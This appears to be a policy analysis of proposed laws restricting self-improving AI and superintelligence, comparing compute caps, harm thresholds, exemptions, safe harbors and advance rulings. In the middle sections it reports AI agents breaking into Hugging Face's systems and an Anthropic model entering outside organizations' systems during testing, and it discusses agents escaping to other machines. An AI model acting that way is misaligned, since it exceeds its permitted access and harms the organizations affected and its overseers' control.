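A limit on finished models still lets companies accumulate better algorithms, as Zach Stein-Perlman objected in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. Several legislators would therefore restrict the research itself. Ro Khanna's bill would outlaw AI that improves itself until the federal government has safeguards in place, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026). A milder federal bill from Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have government evaluators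 test whether models can do AI research on their own. The evaluators could also ask companies how much of this work goes ahead without human review.

California's proposal is the most specific. On 7 December 2026, state senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta presented the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), it would cap the share of computing power that the largest laboratories can devote to recursive self-improvement and make them wait before using new models internally to train others. The laboratories would publish monthly reports on how they use their computing power, independent evaluators would verify the reports, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the limits every quarter. A second Focal News article, *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with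 New Oversight Bills* (2026), reports that the office could impose the limits only after an official finding that AI was advancing at a threatening pace. A separate bill from state senator Jerry McNerney would pause self-improvement research.

Becker said his bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories, but did not name them. It would not cover the university group whose agent runs experiments overnight, so it is far narrower than either of the September texts. A sixth laboratory would be less sure of staying exempt, because it could enter the top five if a rival slowed down.

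A percentage cap also lets the total computing power used for self-improvement grow. A laboratory that may use 10% of its chips for self-improvement can use 100,000 if it has one million, and 200,000 if it buys another million. The state would also have to decide what counts as self-improvement, since a better coding assistant is both a product the company can sell and a tool its own researchers use to build the next model.

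Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes ways to track how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its computing power. Evaluators would need the computing power data to enforce California's cap. But a laboratory could stay within the cap while AI did a growing share of its research, because a share of computing power doesn't measure how much of the work AI does. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor measurements like these from inside the company.

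### Limits by company size

The simplest way to protect universities and start-ups is to apply the rules only to large companies. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* described California's SB 53 as a requirement for the largest AI companies. As enacted, its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. A start-up below either threshold can easily tell that these duties don't apply to it.

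Revenue is a good test for a transparency law, because large companies can easily afford the paperwork, but it is a worse test for a ban. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded in 2024 to build a safe superintelligence, raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell. A limit on how much a company spends on computing power would cover it, as long as the law also counted spending by subsidiaries and contractors.

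### Deaths and damage

Anthropic has been lobbying Congress for a bill that defines its target by the harm a model could do. Under the October 2026 draft, the government could block a release only if the model risked causing $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or injuries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, which relies on reporting by Politico. Independent evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would examine the models. The laboratories could pay the evaluators, provided the payment didn't affect their independence.

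A threshold of 50 deaths gives a retailer no reason to worry about a chatbot that explains its returns policy. Makers of powerful models have less certainty, because the threshold as reported doesn't specify how likely the harm has to be. A model that can answer advanced biology questions adds at least a tiny risk of a deadly attack. If a one-in-a-million risk were enough, the government could block nearly every general-purpose model. If the risk had to reach one in ten, it would have to allow a model with a 9% chance of helping somebody cause a massacre.

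The draft also applies at release, which may be too late. OpenAI's experimental models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing, before anyone would have had to apply to release them. A harm threshold could still work well alongside rules on testing and internal use, because it exempts nearly all harmless products.

### General models in specialized jobs

Miotti told The Epoch Times that governments could ban superintelligence and limit work on its precursors without affecting "many benign specialised AI applications" (Friedman, 2025, *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*). A Labour politician similarly argued in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* that a bill aimed at the most powerful systems could let specialized tools thrive.

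This is true of a program trained only to read X-rays, which has no precursor skills to improve.

Suppose a hospital uses a general-purpose model to summarize patient records. Under ControlAI's May draft, the hospital could keep using it, since the draft doesn't forbid the use of models with precursor skills. The supplier would have more trouble building the next version, because a model that is better at following long, complicated records will often be better at programming too, and therefore at breaking into computers. The supplier could try to remove the hacking skill, but hacking and programming draw on much of the same knowledge. The hospital might therefore never get a better model.

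The word "many" makes Miotti's statement hard to dispute, but the statement leaves out a large group of specialized users. MIRI's agreement would treat the hospital in much the same way, because Scher and colleagues want to preserve access to current, safe applications while halting the training of more powerful general models. Although they want to halt frontier AI for decades, the American bill would be stricter on this point, because its ban on possession and deployment could take away the model the hospital already has.

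The table applies six definitions of what is banned to the hospital and three other projects. In the last project, a small team turns an open model into an agent that keeps improving itself.

| Line | University's overnight agent | Hospital's current model | Leading laboratory's next model | Small team's self-improving agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> training operations | Allowed | Allowed | Banned if over the limit | Missed |
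| Perplexity | Allowed | Allowed | Banned if past the limit | Missed |
| Autonomy, generality and intelligence | Depends on the model it runs on | Allowed if it only summarizes | Depends on its autonomy | Caught |
| California's cap | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed within the cap | Missed |
| Anthropic's harm threshold | Allowed | Allowed | Release blocked if too risky | Missed until release |
| American precursor clause | Banned | Banned if it can hack | Banned if it has a listed trait | Caught |

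The only two lines that cover the small team also threaten the university's agent. Both groups let a model do research unattended, and they may use much the same software. They differ in how far the agent gets, which neither group can know at the start. Legislators who think a small team could never get far without a large data center can leave the small team uncovered to spare the university. Those who share MIRI's fear of a sudden leap in efficiency will find that harder.

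### Finding five projects among ten thousand

Even an accurate test can flag more harmless projects than real targets when the targets are rare. Suppose five of 10,000 AI projects are real attempts to build superintelligence, and a test catches all five but wrongly flags 1% of the others. That 1% is about 100 projects, so the test flags about 20 harmless projects for every real target.

A second test can remove most of these false alarms. Suppose it catches four of the five targets and wrongly flags 5% of harmless projects, and that the two tests' errors are independent.

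| What the law requires | Harmless projects flagged | Targets caught |
|---|---|---|
| First test | 100 | 5 |
| Both tests | 5 | 4 |
| Either test | 595 | 5 |

Requiring both tests spares 95 harmless projects but misses one real target. The improvement would probably be smaller in practice, because tests tend to make the same mistakes. For example, a large general model built for drug discovery may exceed a compute limit and also score high on a test of broad ability. If the second test also flagged half of the 100 harmless projects flagged by the first, requiring both would spare only 50.

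The gap would probably be worse than the table suggests, because developers can adapt their projects to the law. If a ban covers only projects that meet two conditions, a developer can evade it by avoiding one of them, for instance by fine-tuning an existing model to stay under a compute limit. Each further condition adds another way to evade the ban. The projects that escape it may well belong to the people who tried hardest to hide them. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, which would let ministers shut down data centers in an emergency, defines superintelligence as AI that can autonomously "compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Read literally, this excludes a system that can do the first two but not the third.

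The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what happens to the people flagged. If officials only ask questions, 105 reviews at $100,000 each cost $10.5 million, which is cheap if one of them prevents a catastrophe. But 100 false alarms are intolerable if the people flagged face prison. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes compute thresholds as an "initial filter" for finding models that may be dangerous. A regulator could similarly use a broad test to choose which projects to examine, and require much stronger evidence before banning one.

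The number of people a test deters also depends on whether they can run it themselves. If all 10,000 developers can work out their results beforehand, as they can with a compute limit, the 9,895 harmless projects that pass can go ahead without risking a penalty. If nobody can, every harmless developer faces a 1% chance of being flagged by mistake. If being flagged leads to the $1 billion penalty in the earlier example, the expected loss is $10 million. That would make any project worth less than $10 million not worth the risk, so a test that would have flagged 100 harmless projects could stop thousands.

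## Exemptions, safe harbors and advance rulings

A test that wrongly flags 100 projects does less damage if their developers have a way to clear themselves. The council that put up the "No wheels" sign could exempt prams by name. It could announce that wheels under 30 centimeters across don't break the rule, which is a safe harbor. Or it could let visitors ask the warden beforehand and rely on the answer, which is an advance ruling. Legislators have used all three in laws about dangerous or sensitive work.

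### Poisons for peaceful purposes

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the weapons without banning the chemistry behind them. It treats toxic chemicals as weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. A waterworks can therefore store tonnes of chlorine, even though the convention bans armies from loading it into shells.

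The limit on types and quantities lets inspectors check a stated purpose against physical evidence. The strictest limits apply to the most dangerous substances, such as sarin and ricin, of which a country may hold no more than one tonne in total. The rules for a laboratory depend on how much it makes in a year, so a chemist can tell which ones apply by weighing the product. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams for research or medicine doesn't have to declare anything. One that makes between 100 grams and 10 kilograms needs its government's approval and has to accept international inspection.

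By July 2023 the treaty's members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes, and the chemical industry had kept operating throughout. States have also used the permitted purposes as cover for abuse. Syria joined in 2013, and international investigators later found that its air force had dropped cylinders of chlorine, which any country may own. In 2002 Russian forces ended a siege at a Moscow theater by pumping in an opioid gas, which killed more than 120 hostages. Law enforcement is a permitted purpose, and members did not vote to exclude such gases from that exemption until 2021.

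### Research meant for publication

US export controls exempt research meant for publication. This exemption comes from National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan signed in 1985. The directive says that the government should control sensitive research by classifying it, and should otherwise leave fundamental research unrestricted. "Fundamental" covers basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, but not work that a company keeps to itself.

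This has given American universities a fairly clear rule for 40 years. They still worry about informal side deals that let a sponsor block a paper, because their export offices may never hear of these deals.

The directive wouldn't protect anyone from a superintelligence ban, because "applicable U.S. statutes" override it and S. 5493 would be one. Copying its exemption into the ban would favor published research, but a published method for training powerful AI cheaply is what Yudkowsky and Soares fear most. Intention to publish is a poor test for work that could be dangerous in anybody's hands, though it suits work whose main danger is that a foreign company might profit from it.

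### Europe's exemption and the escaped agents

The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development on any AI system or model before its developer puts it on the market or into service. These exemptions let universities experiment freely, but they also let leading laboratories do so with unreleased models.

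In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organizations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the EU's AI Office was asking questions. The office found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient and sent both formal requests for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December. Formal investigations could open this month and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies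 as probes loom*.

The wording of the exemption helps the companies, since they were testing. But its last sentence excludes "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing outside a laboratory or simulated environment. The companies had planned simulations, but the agents ended up on other people's computers, so whether the exemption applies may depend on which test regulators consider, the one the companies planned or the one that took place. The exemption also covers only work done before release, so it wouldn't help with a model that was already on sale at the time.

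If the companies won, the AI Act would not apply to the incidents, but other laws still would. The exemption requires research to comply with other EU law, and breaking into computers is a crime throughout the EU.

A ban on superintelligence couldn't copy an exemption that lasts until release, because a system might cause harm before then. It could instead exempt research for as long as the system stays on the developer's own machines. A university group can meet that condition by disconnecting a few computers from the internet. The condition would be harder to meet for a company testing whether an agent can browse the web, and that agent is also the one that might escape to other machines.

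### Good-faith hackers

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Researchers act in good faith if they access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, do so in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to make such systems safer. Someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet doesn't qualify. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime specialists before charging anyone under the Act.

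The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that defends such researchers, called the policy a good start but said it didn't go far enough. Companies can still sue researchers under the same law, and the policy doesn't bind courts or state prosecutors. In 2021 Missouri's governor threatened a newspaper reporter with prosecution for discovering that a state website exposed teachers' Social Security numbers. The local prosecutor eventually declined to bring charges, but a federal policy could not have required that. The department said it had never wanted to prosecute good-faith research, so the policy probably changed what researchers feared more than what prosecutors did.

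A policy of not prosecuting leaves the conduct illegal, and the next attorney general can withdraw the policy. In 2013, for example, the Justice Department told prosecutors in a memo to mostly leave alone businesses that followed their state's marijuana laws. Attorney General Jeff Sessions canceled the memo in January 2018. Medical marijuana businesses were safer than the rest because Congress had barred the department from spending money to interfere with state medical marijuana programs, and a federal appeals court had already held that defendants who fully complied with state law could use that provision to stop their prosecutions.

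The difference matters to the company in the earlier example, which had a 2% chance of a $1 billion penalty. Suppose the government promises not to prosecute projects like the company's, but there is a 30% chance that a later government withdraws the promise within the five years that federal prosecutors usually have to bring charges. The company's risk falls from 2% to 0.6%, and its expected loss from $20 million to $6 million. It would now go ahead with a project worth $10 million but still give up one worth $5 million. A safe harbor in the statute could save both, because Congress can't repeal it and then punish people for what they did while it was in force.

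Security research has a safe harbor of this stronger kind under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The Librarian of Congress can exempt groups of users from the ban on breaking digital locks, and since 2016 one exemption has covered good-faith security research. Copyright owners can't win a case under that ban against someone who meets the conditions. But each exemption lasts three years, after which researchers have to ask for it again.

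People can misuse the label of good-faith research. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers, and the company paid them $100,000 through a program meant to reward researchers who report security flaws. A jury later convicted Uber's security chief of obstructing a federal investigation. Stealing data and demanding payment doesn't meet the definition of good faith, but investigators took about a year to learn of the breach.

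### Asking first

A safe harbor helps only people who can tell that they meet its conditions. Others need someone to tell them whether they do, and the usefulness of that answer depends on who has to honor it.

| Scheme | Who answers | Time and cost | Who has to honor the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-action letter on US securities law | Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | No fee, no general deadline | Not the courts, private plaintiffs or the commissioners |
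| Private letter ruling on US tax | Lawyers at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) | Standard fee of $43,700 in 2025; a fast track for some corporate questions aims for 12 weeks | The IRS, for that taxpayer only |
| US export classification | The Commerce Department | No fee; 14 days under its regulations | The Commerce Department, not the State Department, which controls military items |
| UK embryo research license | A committee of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority | About four months for the first gene-editing project | Everyone, while the license lasts |

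In a no-action letter, SEC staff tell a company that they would not recommend enforcement if it did what it described. Companies usually treat this as enough to go ahead, although it is only a promise about the staff's advice. The staff can also stop answering requests. They normally answer hundreds a year about whether a company may leave a shareholder's proposal off the ballot, but in November 2025 they announced that they would stop giving substantive answers to most of these for the coming season.

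The IRS publishes its rulings with the names removed, but other taxpayers can't rely on them. The IRS can revoke a ruling if the taxpayer left out an important fact, though it usually doesn't revoke one retroactively if the taxpayer was honest. The fee is trivial for a large company but more than twice the budget of a research group with $20,000.

Tax rulings also show how private answers can turn into favors. Ireland gave Apple rulings in 1991 and 2007 that let it pay very little tax on its European profits. In 2016 the European Commission decided that the rulings were illegal state aid and ordered Ireland to recover up to €13 billion, and the EU's highest court upheld the order in 2024. The Commission didn't have to honor the Irish tax authority's rulings, and an AI company with a secret ruling from a friendly minister might be no better protected. Its competitors would also have good reason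 to complain.

Export classification has a short legal deadline, but meeting it depends on the agency's staff. In fiscal 2023 the Commerce Department decided 37,943 export license applications in an average of 38 days each and refused 2%, according to Reuters. By August 2025 thousands of applications were stuck in what Reuters described as the longest backlog in more than 30 years.

Embryo research is the closest match to a ban with exceptions, because British law makes it a crime without a license. Applicants must show that their research requires human embryos and serves a purpose listed in the law. They may not keep an embryo beyond 14 days, and a license lasts at most three years. In September 2015 Kathy Niakan of the Francis Crick Institute in London applied to edit genes in embryos, which many people found alarming, and the licensing committee approved her application in January 2016.

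An unfamiliar question can take much longer. Teams in London and Newcastle applied in November 2006 to create embryos from human cells and animal eggs. The authority held a public consultation and didn't grant the licenses until January 2008. Even with licenses, the scientists failed to win research grants. Case-by-case licensing suits embryo research because few laboratories do it. A system built for a few dozen projects could not handle applications from every computer science department in the country.

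### What the two texts offer

Neither text gives the university group a way to get a binding answer before it starts. The American entries in the table are based on Reason, Roll Call, Stan and the sponsors' summary.

| Tool | US bill | UK draft |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption for research | None reported | None, and a benefit to research is no defense to intentional development |
| Safe harbor | None reported | None for taking the prescribed precautions; a self-reporting scheme would follow |
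| Advance ruling | Approval of advanced AI after the pause; none reported for precursor traits | None |
| Intent | Recklessness is enough | Recklessness is enough for the main offense, but not for automated AI research |
| Lower penalties | None reported | Judges must consider the offender's role, precautions and cooperation |
| Expiry date | None for the ban; the pause ends on a condition | None for the offenses |
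| Scheduled review | None reported | Every six months for the precautions |

The approval process for advanced AI in S. 5493 comes closest to an advance ruling, but nothing in the published descriptions suggests that the new department could approve a system with a banned trait. If it could not, a group with a tiny model that automates research would have nobody to ask for approval.

ControlAI's draft requires intent for its offense of automated AI research, but only intent to do the research. A professor who deliberately sets an agent to run experiments overnight meets that requirement, even if she opposes building superintelligence. Requiring prosecutors to prove that she wanted to build a superintelligence would fully protect her, but it would also protect a large laboratory that built one while insisting that it only wanted a better coding assistant.

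Legislators could instead punish only developers who carry on after a warning. Prosecutors would have to prove that a developer had seen test results showing a forbidden ability, or had received a notice from the regulator, and went ahead anyway. A laboratory surprised by its own model would have a chance to stop. Because developers might avoid running tests so that they never see such results, the law would also have to require the tests.

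Penalties can also separate honest mistakes from defiance. The US Environmental Protection Agency waives the punitive part of a fine for companies that find a violation through regular checks, report it within 21 days and fix it. These companies may still have to pay back what they gained by breaking the rule, and repeat offenders don't qualify. In ControlAI's draft, developers who fail to take the precautions face a fine. For automated AI research, the maximum penalty is the same for a student's first offense as for a laboratory director's tenth, and the judge decides whether to punish them differently.

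The draft's protection for whistleblowers appears to contain a mistake that changing one word would fix. Clause 24 grants immunity "from prosecution under this Part" to people who report offenses in good faith. The clause is in Part 4, which deals with enforcement, while the offenses of developing superintelligence and automating AI research are in Parts 2 and 3. Read literally, the clause could protect an engineer who reported her own team's project from a charge of obstructing an inspector, but not from the charge that carries a life sentence.

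Expiry dates force legislators to reconsider a law that deters more than they expected. U.S. Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would set up a federal program to test advanced AI. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to Quiver Quantitative. Congress doesn't always narrow a law when it comes up for renewal. It set 16 surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent a few months after that date.

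An expiry date can also make investors wait, as Bernanke's rule implies, because they know exactly when they will learn whether the restrictions will continue. A laboratory that wanted to build superintelligence could buy chips and prepare for the day the ban ended. It would make more sense to keep the ban on superintelligence permanent and let only the precursor provisions expire, since those cause most of the spillover and depend most on today's guesses about how AI will develop.

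A scheduled review has less effect on investment because the law stays in force unless somebody changes it. ControlAI's draft requires a review of the precautions but not of the list of precursors. To renew an emergency direction, the Home Secretary must review it and give Parliament reasons. Parliament could apply the same procedure to the list, so that a skill or type of research would drop off unless the Home Secretary reviewed it and gave reasons for keeping it.

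### A university group applies

Parliament could amend ControlAI's draft to provide for advance rulings. The draft already lets the Home Secretary delegate enforcement to a public authority, and the amendment could let the same authority issue the rulings. Its staff would need to understand machine learning, so it might borrow experts from the government's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models.

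The professor wants an agent to choose, run and compare experiments on small language models every night for a year. No person would approve each stage, so the agent would have "material autonomy" and the work would be a crime without a ruling. Her application has four parts:

- **Scale.** The agent will train 1,000 models a month, each with 100 million parameters, on two billion tokens apiece. One run takes 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, and the year's work takes 1.4 × 10<sup>22</sup>, about one seven-hundredth of the American pause threshold.
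- **The agent.** It runs on an existing open model with 30 billion parameters. It has no internet access and cannot change its own parameters.
- **Expected results.** The group hopes to find a training method that needs about 10% fewer operations.
- **Stopping conditions.** The agent halts if it finds a saving of more than 30% or tries to reach another network. A named researcher reads its logs every morning.

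If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the group may start. In the United States, a company can likewise begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it applies unless the FDA objects. Permission by default would be reckless for a leading laboratory's next model, so Parliament would have to limit it to projects below a set amount of computing power.

On day 12 an official asks whether the agent could rewrite the program that controls it, and the group moves that program to a separate machine. On day 26 the authority approves the project for a year, on condition that the group keeps the logs and lets inspectors see them. The ruling binds the Home Office, prosecutors and the courts as long as the application is accurate and the group follows it. It also covers the students, the foundation that funds the work and the cloud company that supplies the computers, because any of them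 could otherwise stop the project out of fear. The authority publishes a summary so that similar groups can see how it decided.

In the fifth month, the agent finds a method that cuts the number of operations by 60%. It halts, and the professor reports the result within three days, as the ruling requires. Everything the group did before the halt remains lawful. If the ruling became void as soon as the results exceeded expectations, the group would have a strong reason to delete the logs.

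The authority now has two weeks to decide. Many savings on small models disappear on larger ones, so it allows one supervised test on a model with a billion parameters. If the saving disappears, the agent can resume. If it holds up, the authority may forbid further experiments and ask the group not to publish. A student could lose a thesis chapter, but nobody goes to prison for a discovery they reported.

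The ruling doesn't bind American prosecutors, so a collaborator in Boston would still need separate advice under S. 5493. If the professor had secretly connected the agent to the internet, the ruling would not protect her. A refusal would leave her worse off than if she had never applied, because she could no longer say that she didn't know the work was forbidden.

An official approval removes the university compliance office's main reason to refuse a harmless project. But the office might then demand one for every project, even those that nobody thinks the ban covers. If 2,000 groups apply each year and each application takes two days of staff time, the authority needs about 20 people working 200 days a year. With only ten, it would fall 1,000 applications behind in the first year, and a group that applied at the end of that year would wait another year for an answer. Parliament could keep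 the queue short by exempting the smallest projects automatically, as the chemical weapons treaty does for laboratories below 100 grams.

### Every exemption is a way around the ban

Supporters of a strict ban have good reason to dislike exemptions. After the international moratorium on commercial whaling began in 1986, Japan continued to hunt under a treaty clause that lets governments issue permits for scientific research. It killed about 3,600 minke whales in the Antarctic in a program that began in 2005, and the meat went on sale. In 2014, nearly nine years after the program began, the International Court of Justice ruled that it was not "for purposes of scientific research".

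An AI laboratory could do the same far more easily, because much of its work really is research. If the ban exempted universities, a company could fund a university institute and move its staff there. If it exempted safety research, companies would add a safety goal to nearly every project.

The judges in the whaling case asked whether the number of whales Japan planned to kill was reasonable for its stated research questions, and found that it was not. A size limit in the statute would have settled the question without nine years of argument. For automated AI research, Parliament could exempt anyone who uses fewer than 10<sup>23</sup> operations a year. The professor's project would qualify, since it would use about a seventh of that limit, but a company could not use the exemption to train a leading model.

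A company could try to avoid the limit by splitting its work into 100 projects of 10<sup>23</sup> operations each. This wouldn't produce a large model, but the combined experiments could still lead to a large discovery. The limit therefore has to apply to the total work under the same control, including work the company pays others to do. The treaty's one-tonne limit works this way, so a country can't get around it by storing its sarin in several places.

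Registration would show the regulator who is using the exemption and how much computing power they say they need. It would take an honest group about an hour, and a false entry would be easier to prosecute than a disputed claim that some work counts as research. The register would also be useful to spies and thieves, so the government would have to keep the details secret.

Inspection gives people a reason to tell the truth on the form. If inspectors visit 5% of registered projects at random each year, a developer who cheats on a project for three years has about a 14% chance of a visit. That chance is low, so inspectors should spend most of their time on the largest projects and make a few random visits to the rest. ControlAI's draft already includes suitable powers. Inspectors could enter a laboratory, test its AI systems and forbid the developer from watching, so that nobody learns how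 to train a model to pass.

None of this addresses the fear that a small team could stumble on a much more efficient way to build powerful AI. Such a discovery might be possible under any size limit, and the team could copy the method to a memory stick before an inspector arrived. People who think this is likely should oppose exempting automated AI research, even for the professor. They have much less reason to oppose exempting the retailer that answers customers' questions with an open model or the hospital that summarizes patient records, because neither is looking for better ways to train AI.
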